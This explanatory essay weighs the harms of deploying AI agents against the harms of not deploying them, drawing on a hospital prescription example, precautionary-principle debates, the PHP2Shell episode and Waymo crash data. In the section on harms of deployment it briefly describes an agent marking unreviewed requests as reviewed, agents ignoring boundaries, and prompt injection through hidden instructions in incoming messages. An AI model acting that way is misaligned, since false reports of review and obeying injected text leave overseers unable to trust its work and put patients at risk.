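# Weighing the risks of not deploying AI agents against the risks of deploying them

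## What counting the risks of inaction involves

Weighing the risks of not deploying AI agents means measuring the harm that follows from not deploying them in the same way as the harm that follows from deploying them, without assuming that either choice is harmless. For example, a hospital might be deciding whether to let an AI agent renew repeat prescriptions. The agent would read each request, check the patient's record for drug interactions and overdue blood tests, and send the order to the pharmacy. A pharmacist would review only the cases it flags. If the hospital deploys the agent, some patients may get a wrong dose because of the agent's mistakes. If it doesn't, the current staff will keep handling renewals, and they also make mistakes.

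An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on the world through software or machines, with limited human direction. The prescription system is an agent because most of its orders go out before anyone has read them, whereas a chatbot that drafts a letter for a doctor to sign is not one. Deployment means putting an agent to real use. The developer that builds the agent, the organisation that adopts it, and the regulator that permits it can each allow or stop its deployment.

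Refusing to deploy an agent affects its developer, a hospital and a regulator differently. A developer that holds an agent back loses sales and learns nothing about how it behaves in real use. If it releases the agent too early, it risks lawsuits and lost customers, though much of the injury falls on other people. If a hospital wrongly refuses an agent or adopts one too early, its own patients bear the harm. A regulator is blamed for approving a bad agent but earns nothing from a good one, and its refusal also binds hospitals that could have used the agent safely. Who should answer for a failure is also unsettled: Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists, among the open problems of AI governance, whether the companies that develop a system or the customers that buy it should be accountable. Anyone who claims that inaction is harmful should therefore specify who is harmed. A developer's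 lost revenue is a real cost to the developer, but a hospital can't use it to judge how inaction affects patients.

### Two ways to be wrong

The right choice depends on whether the agent would do more good than harm compared with the baseline, which is what would happen without it. Nobody knows this for certain when making the choice.

| | Agent would do more good than harm | Agent would do more harm than good |
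|---|---|---|
| **Deploy** | Correct decision | Mistaken deployment |
| **Refuse or delay** | Mistaken refusal | Correct decision |

A delay counts as a refusal for as long as it lasts.

Statisticians call such errors Type I (a false positive) and Type II (a false negative), but writers on regulation apply these labels in opposite ways. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critique of the US drug regulator, uses Type 1 for allowing a harmful drug. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), also writing about the FDA in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, call the same error Type II. In research on hazards, a false positive means wrongly asserting that a substance does damage, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* can describe a preference for Type I errors as the cautious one. The meanings of these labels depend on the starting assumption, unlike those of "mistaken deployment"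 and "mistaken refusal".

The two errors also leave different evidence. To use invented figures, staff at the hospital let 60 harmful prescriptions through in a year. The agent would catch 40 of those but add 15 of its own. Deploying it would cut the number of harmed patients from 60 to 35, so refusing it is a mistake that leaves 25 more patients harmed each year.

With the agent in place, 35 patients have records showing that the agent approved the order that hurt them, and a lawyer or journalist could find them all. The 40 patients the agent spared never learn of it. Without the agent, 60 patients are harmed, and their records show a tired pharmacist or a missed blood test. Nobody can tell from those records which 40 the agent would have spared. Those 40 are statistical victims of the refusal to deploy it. The probabilities imply that they exist, but no one can identify them beforehand,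 and perhaps not afterwards either. The people injured by a bad deployment are more often identifiable victims, with names and a traceable cause.

A mistaken refusal can last longer than a mistaken approval. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* calls the approval of a harmful drug "self-correcting", since the injuries come to light and the regulator can act on them. A hospital that refuses a good agent collects no data on it and may never discover the mistake. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the drug regulator puts too much weight on errors of commission, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Omission bias, the habit of judging harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, also favors inaction.

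The pattern has exceptions, which matter when it is used to argue for deployment. Sometimes a refusal has a named victim. Abigail Burroughs, whose case Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe, had cancer, and her family tried without success to get her an experimental drug. Deployment can also harm people who are visible only in statistics. For years officials disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved the link to lung disease, and an agent that is slightly worse than a clerk at a million small decisions could do harm that is just as hard to notice. In the hospital example, 15 new errors among many thousands of renewals might go unnoticed, and then the mistake would not correct itself.

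### The precautionary principle and its critics

Regulators have long had to decide before the evidence was complete, and many have turned to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for, or permit, protective action before anyone has proved harm. In the mid-1970s, German environmental policy was based on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counted versions of the principle in at least fourteen international documents.

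The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The states that adopted the declaration agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In the hospital example, if early reports suggest that the agent misreads kidney function, a regulator may require a pharmacist's signature on the affected orders without waiting for a trial to settle the matter.

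The strong form goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, as a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists did when they met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, gave a stricter version in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2002. He said that a risky activity should not go ahead until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Under that version, a hospital could not use the prescription agent until its developer had shown that it would not injure patients.

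Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle as a truism that is useful when an industry demands proof of harm before it will accept any safeguard. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the strong form, read this way, forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some such risk.

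Sunstein gives the example of the Clinton administration's proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and might save over a hundred lives annually, or as few as five. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that in parts of the West and Midwest, the expense of removing arsenic had already closed water companies, and people had then dug wells with worse water. The strong precautionary principle therefore requires both tightening the standard, because arsenic may kill people, and leaving it alone, because water from the wells may kill them too. A hospital deciding whether to deploy an AI agent faces the same conflict, since both its staff's errors and the agent's could harm patients. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the strong principle only because they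 overlook some of the risks.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his version of the precautionary principle a straw man, because most formulations respond only to severe dangers and the harms of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a shift in the burden of proof that makes firms research the risks they create. A regulator can ask for proof of safety up to a stated standard short of certainty, which gives a developer a reason to collect evidence it might otherwise prefer not to have.

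The most careful reply is in the philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Steel first rejects the easy repair of ignoring any risk below some threshold of evidence, because the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of the precaution pass the same threshold. His own version has three adjustable parts: a harm condition (how bad the outcome must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be), and a precaution to take when both hold. These parts must fit together proportionally, which involves two tests. Consistency requires that the rule used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly among the precautions that pass the consistency test.

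In climate policy, for example, the harm condition could be set at catastrophe. Unchecked warming meets that condition, in Steel's view, because many millions of people could suffer severely. A carbon tax that lowers world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050 does not meet it. The rule therefore recommends the tax and provides no grounds for rejecting it.

The result is less helpful for the hospital. If the harm condition is "a patient may die", refusing the agent meets it as surely as deploying it does, so refusal fails the consistency test. If the condition is catastrophe, neither choice meets it and the rule doesn't apply. Steel's reply works where the harm is far greater on one side than the other, as it might be for an agent that controls a power grid. Most ordinary deployments still require a comparison of expected harms. Even in the extreme cases, much depends on what counts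 as a "catastrophe", and the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel never defines the term clearly enough to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

Official practice has already moved some way towards counting the risks of both action and inaction. European Commission guidance adopted in 2000 requires precautionary measures to be based on an examination of the benefits and costs "of action or lack of action".

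### Trading one risk for another

In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a method for weighing the risk a regulation is meant to reduce against the risks it creates or increases. They call the first the target risk and the others countervailing risks. One of their cases is American fuel-economy rules, which led manufacturers to make smaller cars. Graham argues that more people died in crashes as a result.

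Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* describes how Graham and Wiener sort these trade-offs by whether the new harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people. Suppose the hospital refuses the agent to avoid dosing errors. If its overworked staff then make dosing errors with the same patients, that is a risk offset. If the patients wait longer and run out of tablets, that is risk substitution. If the hospital moves pharmacists from the wards to the renewals desk and dosing errors rise among inpatients instead, that is a risk transfer. If it takes nurses from the emergency department and people with chest pain wait longer, that is risk transformation, because both the harm and the people affected are different. Decision-makers most easily overlook harm to people outside their remit, whom Graham and Wiener describe as an "omitted voice".

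Steel distrusts the method because, he argues, its users search for the bad side effects of regulation and ignore the good ones, which gives them an endless supply of reasons not to regulate. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers, fairly, that this is a complaint about the people who have used the method so far. For AI agents, the lesson is to count the side benefits of not deploying them as well. For example, pharmacists whose hospital keeps them on prescription renewals may notice problems no one asked them to look for.

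### The harms on each side

People who warn about inaction usually have three harms in mind. The first is the injuries that the agent would have prevented. The second is that less careful actors may deploy something worse if a careful developer or hospital holds back. The third is that staff who never work with agents do not learn to supervise them or to notice when they fail. Deployment can also erode skills, though, since a pharmacist who leaves renewal checks to an agent may lose the ability to do them. All three harms are claims about what would have happened under a different decision, so vendors can assert them and cautious institutions can dismiss them with little evidence.

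The harms of deployment should be described just as specifically. An agent can make an error in its task. Someone can misuse it, for instance to obtain drugs with forged requests. It can also act outside its instructions, as when an agent told to clear a backlog marks unreviewed requests as reviewed. Wray (2026) warns in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* that capable systems can ignore boundaries, and argues for limits on autonomous action while calling indiscriminate restriction a mistake. The article gives no example of an agent ignoring boundaries. Wray also runs an advisory firm that works on AI governance, so commercial interests can favor caution as well as deployment.

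The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

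Some of these cases involve faulty output. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic text and praised Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. Others involve misuse, such as fraudsters using deepfake videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong and persuade fans to send money.

The rise is steep in both sources, but it is hard to convert into an estimate of risk. The totals do not separate agents from chatbots or image generators. Human editors vet the entries in the AI Incident Database, which improves the records but narrows the coverage, with a tilt towards English-language media and prominent cases. The counts also come without a figure for how much people used AI, so they cannot show whether a given use became more dangerous. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share reporting any AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025,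 but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Neither database records the injuries that an agent would have prevented if someone had deployed it.

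## Describing what happens if the agent is not deployed

An agent's benefit is the harm that would occur without it (the baseline) minus the harm that occurs with it, so an error in the baseline makes the estimated benefit wrong too. In the hospital example, refusing the agent left 25 more patients harmed each year because staff were letting 60 harmful prescriptions through. If staff really let through only 30, and the agent still caught two-thirds of them and added 15 errors of its own, refusing it would leave 5 more patients harmed each year, four-fifths fewer than first estimated.

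The baseline is also harder to check than the agent. A developer can test the agent on last year's prescriptions, but nobody can test how the hospital would run next year without it. People tend to assume it would run as it does now, or as the procedure manual describes.

### Four possible baselines

The simplest baseline is that present practice continues, with its own error rate. The hospital can estimate that rate by auditing a random sample of past renewals, including ones that nobody complained about, and having two pharmacists judge each one separately. Incident reports are a poor substitute because they contain only errors that someone noticed and chose to report. The same reviewers should score the agent's test results, or the hospital may hold the agent to a stricter standard than its staff.

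Conditions may also get worse, with renewals rising while pharmacists leave. The hospital can check for this trend in several years of its own workload and vacancy figures. Comparing error rates on well-staffed and short-staffed days gives a rough idea of how further shortages would affect errors. But the same pressures would affect the hospital if it deployed the agent, so it has to forecast conditions both with and without it. Comparing next year's conditions without the agent to this year's conditions with it would exaggerate the agent's benefit.

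A third possibility is that another tool or method takes the agent's place, as coal replaced some of the power from closed nuclear plants. The hospital might buy ordinary software that blocks known drug interactions, or hire another pharmacist. Budget papers, the organisation's behaviour the last time it turned a product down, and the practice of similar hospitals all help to identify the likely substitute. (Whether a less careful rival would deploy an agent instead needs an estimate of its own.)

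Finally, staff may use AI tools without permission, so refusing an agent may not result in the AI-free workplace that organisations often imagine.

### How common unsanctioned use is

The Nuffield Trust's *AI* reports on a survey of 2,108 UK family doctors that the trust, a British health think tank, ran with the Royal College of General Practitioners. Of these doctors, 28 per cent used AI in their clinical work. Thirteen per cent used tools from their practice, 11 per cent used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4 per cent used both. So 15 per cent of all the doctors, and more than half of those using AI, used at least one tool their practice had not supplied. These tools were not necessarily forbidden, since many practices may have no rule about them. The college's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* gives ChatGPT as an example of such a tool and describes a "wild west" in which doctors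 choose without consistent national guidance.

A separate survey supports the same conclusion. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) found that a quarter of family doctors use generative AI, with 95 per cent reporting no formal training.

An approved tool might not bring unsanctioned use under control. In the Nuffield Trust figures, about a quarter of the doctors who used a practice-supplied tool also used one of their own (4 of every 17), compared with about 13 per cent of the other doctors. This is probably because the same enthusiasts use whatever tools they can get. A hospital that counts the end of unsanctioned use as a benefit of its agent therefore needs evidence that the use would end.

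Use also varies within the profession, so a national average could mislead any particular clinic. In the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 15 per cent of doctors under 35 had brought their own AI tools to work, against 8 per cent of those aged 55 or more. Doctors in deprived areas were less likely to use AI at all, and the trust notes that they particularly lacked tools provided by their practices.

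Commercial surveys give very different numbers. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* covers a study of 6,000 employees by the computer maker Lenovo, in which between a fifth and a third used AI outside the control of their IT department. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers a poll of 1,020 workers by the career platform Resume Now, in which 76 per cent had used personally sourced tools for work. Much of the difference must come from who was asked and what counted as use. A hospital would do better to survey its own staff anonymously, promise that nobody will face discipline, and check the answers against network logs, although the logs will miss personal phones.

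A hospital that knows how many people use such tools still doesn't know how much harm results. In a simulation of unmanaged AI adoption in *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), average errors fell by 38 per cent while the worst quarterly losses rose by 56 per cent. These figures come from a model's assumptions, not from any real workplace, but they show why this baseline may need more than one number. If everyone relies on the same chatbot, most days may go better, but a shared mistake may spread much further.

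### The deferral trap

In the white paper *The Deferral Trap* (2026), David Mussington, a former senior infrastructure official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that waiting is least neutral in cybersecurity, because attackers keep working while defenders deliberate. The paper opens with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology partners instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release and wanted defenders to have time to prepare before attackers had something similar.

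In SC Media's *The deferral trap*, Mussington criticises institutions for comparing the risks of adopting AI with a stable baseline in which they can wait and adopt later at no loss. He points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked operation that infiltrated American infrastructure networks to prepare for possible disruption, which means that a compromised utility is at risk even while it waits to adopt AI.

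He describes three ways in which delay makes matters worse:

- **A widening capability gap.** Attackers adopt useful tools as soon as they bring an advantage, while defenders wait for procurement reviews and internal agreement.
- **Expertise that does not form.** People learn to evaluate an AI system's output and detect its failures by using it, so an institution that waits lacks the staff it would need to adopt safely, a claim that studies of skill can test.
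- **Lost influence over standards.** The rules for AI in critical infrastructure are taking shape now, and institutions that stay out leave others to write them.

Mussington criticises waiting, but the remedy he proposes is limited to "governed adoption". He wants systems to require human judgment before anyone produces or acts on a consequential output, and he wants independent records of what people reviewed and approved. The hospital's agent would fail the first requirement because it sends most orders before anyone has read them. A vendor who cites *The Deferral Trap* to support an agent with little supervision leaves out these requirements.

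### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of a large share of the world's websites. In August 2026, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with help from an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Some weeks later, Google's Wiz team, also using AI models, independently found that flaw and a second one, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Together the flaws, which soon became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on almost any server that used PHP. The PHP project released fixes on 21 October.

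The discovery supports Mussington in one respect, because present practice had left a serious hole open that might have stayed open without the AI-assisted audits. Calif also used only generally available models, so a capable attacker could have tried the same thing. But *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier. Their knowledge had evidently not been enough to get it fixed, which suggests that detection was only part of the problem.

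*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. The audits were barely in time if the attackers found the flaws themselves, but if they learned of them from a leak, the defenders' discovery helped to set off the attacks.

The expected mass exploitation did not follow. In *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, Constantin (2026) reports that an official at Germany's cyber agency said planners had expected attackers to move much faster. By 26 October researchers had seen attacks succeed on decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation. Two days later, the tracker on GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) showed about 209,000 attempts and two confirmed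 successes, both against the company's own deliberately vulnerable machines.

Much of the credit belongs to an older defence unrelated to AI. Operating systems shuffle the memory addresses a program uses, so an attacker who can corrupt memory still has to find the right address. Greig (2026) writes in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* that this protection defeated most of the circulating attack code, although one security company had already built a way around it. Conventional filtering also helped. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) dates the company's rule for blocking malicious requests to 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix. CrowdSec sells such protection, but the example shows why a baseline should include the substitutes defenders already have.

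Although the week was quiet for most servers, some were attacked. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) details an attack seen on 25 October and described by researchers at the security firm Dream. The attacker listed about 19,000 exposed firewalls, got version details from some 5,000, narrowed these to 240 targets in four countries and took full control of 25 servers. Three belonged to a US government-affiliated environment. AI coding and hacking tools on the attacker's machines suggest that AI helped. This is one firm's account, and other firms had to withdraw claims of successful attacks that same week, but it fits Mussington's picture of a determined opponent better than the general calm does.

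The slowest part of the defence was installing the fix. On 22 October, by a count that Greig cites, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services ran affected versions and about 1 million ran a fixed one. The fix had been out for only a day, but InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the update. This is a real shortage of expertise, though a good software inventory would do more to address it than practice with AI would. An agent that only finds more flaws is of little use to an organisation that takes weeks to install fixes.

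Pessimistic baselines also caused disruption. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and European and British authorities advised organisations to do the same with exposed systems. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the field had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that question, because patching and shutdowns may have prevented some, and nobody could have known on 21 October how long the memory protection would hold.

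### Where the argument for haste weakens

Mussington writes that the harm from caution "compounds", which is a stronger claim than saying it adds up. If waiting harms 25 people a year, five years of waiting harm 125, or about 186 if the yearly figure grows by a fifth each year. Using the higher total requires evidence that the threat is outgrowing the defence and that a late adopter can't catch up by buying a better tool. The PHP case gives mixed evidence on the first point and none on the second. It also has no bearing on who writes the standards.

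The argument is weaker where there is no adversary. Drug interactions don't become more dangerous because a hospital took six months to test its software. A hospital's baseline can still worsen through staff shortages, but the hospital has to show this from its own records rather than cite the urgency of cybersecurity. The argument does apply to the parts of a hospital's work that involve adversaries, such as people who forge prescription requests.

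An agent is also a new point of attack. An agent that reads incoming messages may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in them, and the attacker gains more if the agent can change more systems. The October attack on PHP illustrates the general problem, since the 25 servers ran firewall software, which organisations install to keep intruders out. The harm from such attacks counts as a risk of deployment, and it grows with the same outside threats that make waiting dangerous.

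### Stating at least two baselines

The table uses invented figures to show how much the comparison between deploying and not deploying the agent can depend on the choice of baseline. In every row, the agent catches two-thirds of the staff's harmful prescriptions and adds errors of its own (15 at the present workload).

| Baseline | Patients harmed without the agent | Patients harmed with it | Effect of deploying |
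|---|---|---|---|
| Staff make as few errors as the manual implies | 9 | 18 | 9 more harmed |
| Present practice, as audited | 60 | 35 | 25 fewer harmed |
| Workload rises by a fifth | 72 | 42 | 30 fewer harmed |
| Hospital buys interaction-checking software instead | 32 | 35 | 3 more harmed |
| Staff use chatbots, and would stop if given the agent | 68 | 35 | 33 fewer harmed |

A cautious committee that trusts the manual will refuse the agent, and a vendor who assumes the workload will grow will recommend it, even if they agree about the agent itself. If the vendor also compares next year's 72 with this year's 35, the claimed benefit rises to 37.

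A workable rule is to write down at least two baselines before estimating the agent's risks. One should be current practice, with its audited error rate, and the other should be the plausible baseline that most weakens the writer's own case. For a vendor, that will usually be the best available substitute. For a reluctant institution, it may be a rising workload or unsanctioned use of AI. Each baseline needs a time period, supporting evidence, and an observation that would show it is wrong. The writer should then project the results with and without the agent under the same conditions.

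If deployment looks better under both baselines, or worse under both, the assessment can move on to the agent itself. If the answer differs between them, more testing of the agent may not help, and the next task is to find out which baseline is true. In the table, the answer depends on whether the hospital would buy the interaction-checking software. The hospital controls that, so it should treat the software as a third option and compare it with the agent directly. A regulator deciding for many similar hospitals doesn't control it and has to estimate how many would buy the software after a refusal. If every hospital would adopt the agent once permitted, permission saves 25 patients a year at each hospital that would otherwise have carried on as before and loses 3 a year at each that would have bought the software. Permission then does more good than harm unless more than 25 in 28 hospitals,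 about 89 per cent, would have bought the software.

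## Estimating the safety benefits forgone

The estimate of 25 patients a year assumed that the agent would handle every renewal at the hospital. The cost of a delay also depends on how many cases the agent would really reach and how long the hospital would go without it. The forgone benefit, meaning the harm the agent would have prevented, is a product of four terms:

**Forgone benefit = exposure × (baseline harm rate − agent's harm rate) × share of cases reached × length of delay**

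Suppose the hospital handles 100,000 renewals a year. Staff let through 0.60 harmful prescriptions per thousand renewals; with the agent, the rate is 0.35. If the agent can take 80% of renewals and the hospital delays deployment by six months, the forgone benefit is 100 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10 patients.

### Where each term goes wrong

Exposure is the number of cases a year in which the harm could occur. The usual error is to count too many, as when a vendor includes every prescription the hospital writes, even those on the wards, which the agent will never handle. The agent can also increase exposure, since people use a service more when it becomes quicker or cheaper.

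The harm rates for staff and for the agent have to come from the same kind of case. If the audit of staff covered all renewals but the test of the agent left out incomplete requests, part of the difference between the rates comes from the mix of requests. The agent's rate usually comes from a test, and its rate in live use may be higher because staff stop checking its work or the forms change. The comparison also has to account for severity, because an agent that prevents 40 rashes and causes 15 fatal overdoses does more harm despite its lower error rate.

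People often assume that an agent will reach 100 per cent of cases. Even a realistic share can mislead, because the cases an agent takes are often the easy ones. Suppose the four-fifths of renewals it handles contain only half of the staff's 60 errors. The agent then catches 20 of those 30 and adds 12 of its own, so it spares 8 patients a year. During a six-month delay it would have spared 4 patients, whereas the simple multiplication gave 10.

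Judging a delay by its length alone can understate or overstate the benefit lost. Suppose an agent would spare 5 patients in its first year, 15 in its second and 25 a year after that. If the hospital starts a year late and rolls the agent out at the same pace, it spares 5 fewer patients in the first year, 10 fewer in the second and 10 fewer in the third. The total loss is 25 patients, a year's benefit at full scale, though a cautious committee may count only the first 5. If the hospital can instead use the year's wait to copy other hospitals and start at full scale, it spares 50 patients over the three years, compared with 45 if it had started early.

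### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best data for filling in the formula. Waymo runs robotaxis in five American metropolitan areas, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that difference amounts to about 55 fewer crashes. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 and 3.77, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes.

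The 55 is the difference between an expected 58 crashes and the roughly 3 that occurred. A count that small is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the expected 58, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Whether the benchmark is fair matters more. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which leaves out freeways. Then they weight the human crash rate towards the districts where the taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, they also adjust for the estimated 32 per cent nationally that nobody reports to the police.

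Without that allowance, the benchmark for injury crashes falls from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate is still 74 per cent lower. The researchers make no such allowance for serious injuries.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, also objects in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with a human average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles answers his point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the car explains little of the difference.

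Whether the baseline should include drunk drivers depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. It shouldn't include them if passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver. Waymo notes that nobody publishes the data needed for a comparison with human taxi drivers.

The company's method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 and split the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96 per cent below the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. The study found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

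A lower total can hide a shift of harm from one group to another, so the breakdown matters. Koopman imagines a country where driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all of the dead are children on school crossings. No such shift has appeared so far. In Waymo's newer figures, pedestrian injury crashes are down by 93 per cent and cyclist injury crashes by 86 per cent. But crash counts leave out incidents such as blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus, so a full estimate would have to add the harm from these to the risks of deployment.

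### An independent check

Waymo's own staff did the peer-reviewed analysis, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written reports of driverless crashes and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This matters because a company must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore.

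Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

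Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that 31 of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study happened with nobody in the Waymo. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52 per cent of driverless crashes across several operators involved unoccupied cars. Crashes of driverless cars are less likely to injure someone than crashes of human-driven cars, and Jang attributes about 42 per cent of that difference to the empty vehicles. This finding concerns how severe crashes are once they happen, so it doesn't justify discounting Waymo's lower crash rate by 42 per cent. Waymo also notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

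Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have 3 or 4 over the distance Waymo has driven, and a fleet half as deadly would have about 2, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. An older calculation quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* found that proving a car's reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

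### Why multiplying up to the whole country fails

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Waymo has 0.20 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so applying that difference to all US driving gives 640,000 crashes avoided annually, which an advocate could present as the yearly harm from delay. But the estimate depends heavily on which city's rates are used. It is about 290,000 with Phoenix's rates (0.10 for humans and 0.01 for Waymo) and nearly 1.2 million with San Francisco's (0.39 and 0.02).

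None of these totals represents the country as a whole. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, its cities get almost no snow, and, as Quartz notes, its cars stay on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Another operator might do worse. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, the cars of Waymo's rival Cruise crashed more often per mile than human drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. Koopman warns that even Waymo's own record may not carry over to its next software release.

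Adding up the gain for every vehicle in the country also counts many crashes twice. Waymo's rates count vehicles in crashes, which is right for comparing one fleet with human drivers. But the 5.9 million crashes reported to American police in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles.

The most neglected problem is that cheap driverless travel may create new trips or draw people away from buses and trains, which Koopman notes are safer per passenger-mile. A driverless mile prevents harm only if it replaces a riskier one. For a fleet that does only a small part of all driving, the right test is therefore what share of its miles replace human driving. At Waymo's crash rates, the service adds injury crashes if fewer than 18 in every 100 of its miles replace human driving. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before its service led to more crashes, but that is the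 wrong test for so small a fleet.

A regulator would do better to estimate the effect on one city. Suppose people in a city drive 10 billion miles a year, robotaxis would cover 0.2 per cent of those miles (20 million), and the regulator is considering delaying the robotaxis by a year. The table uses Waymo's rates for crashes with any injury. "Half" means that half of the robotaxis' miles replace human driving and the rest are new.

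| Crash rates used | Miles that replace human driving | Injury crashes the delay fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| All Waymo cities | All | 62 |
| All Waymo cities | Half | 24 |
| Phoenix | All | 28 |
| Phoenix | Half | 8 |

The benefit is positive in every row, so this regulator would need a reason for the delay. But a company that quotes 62 may be exaggerating the benefit nearly eightfold, even if everything it says about its cars is accurate.

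### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. They modelled 500 scenarios that varied how fast people adopt driverless cars, how fast the cars improve, and how much people drive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents one pair of these scenarios in detail.

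In the early scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 per cent of miles. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the late scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then spread faster, accounting for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across the 500 scenarios, waiting never saves more lives in the long run.

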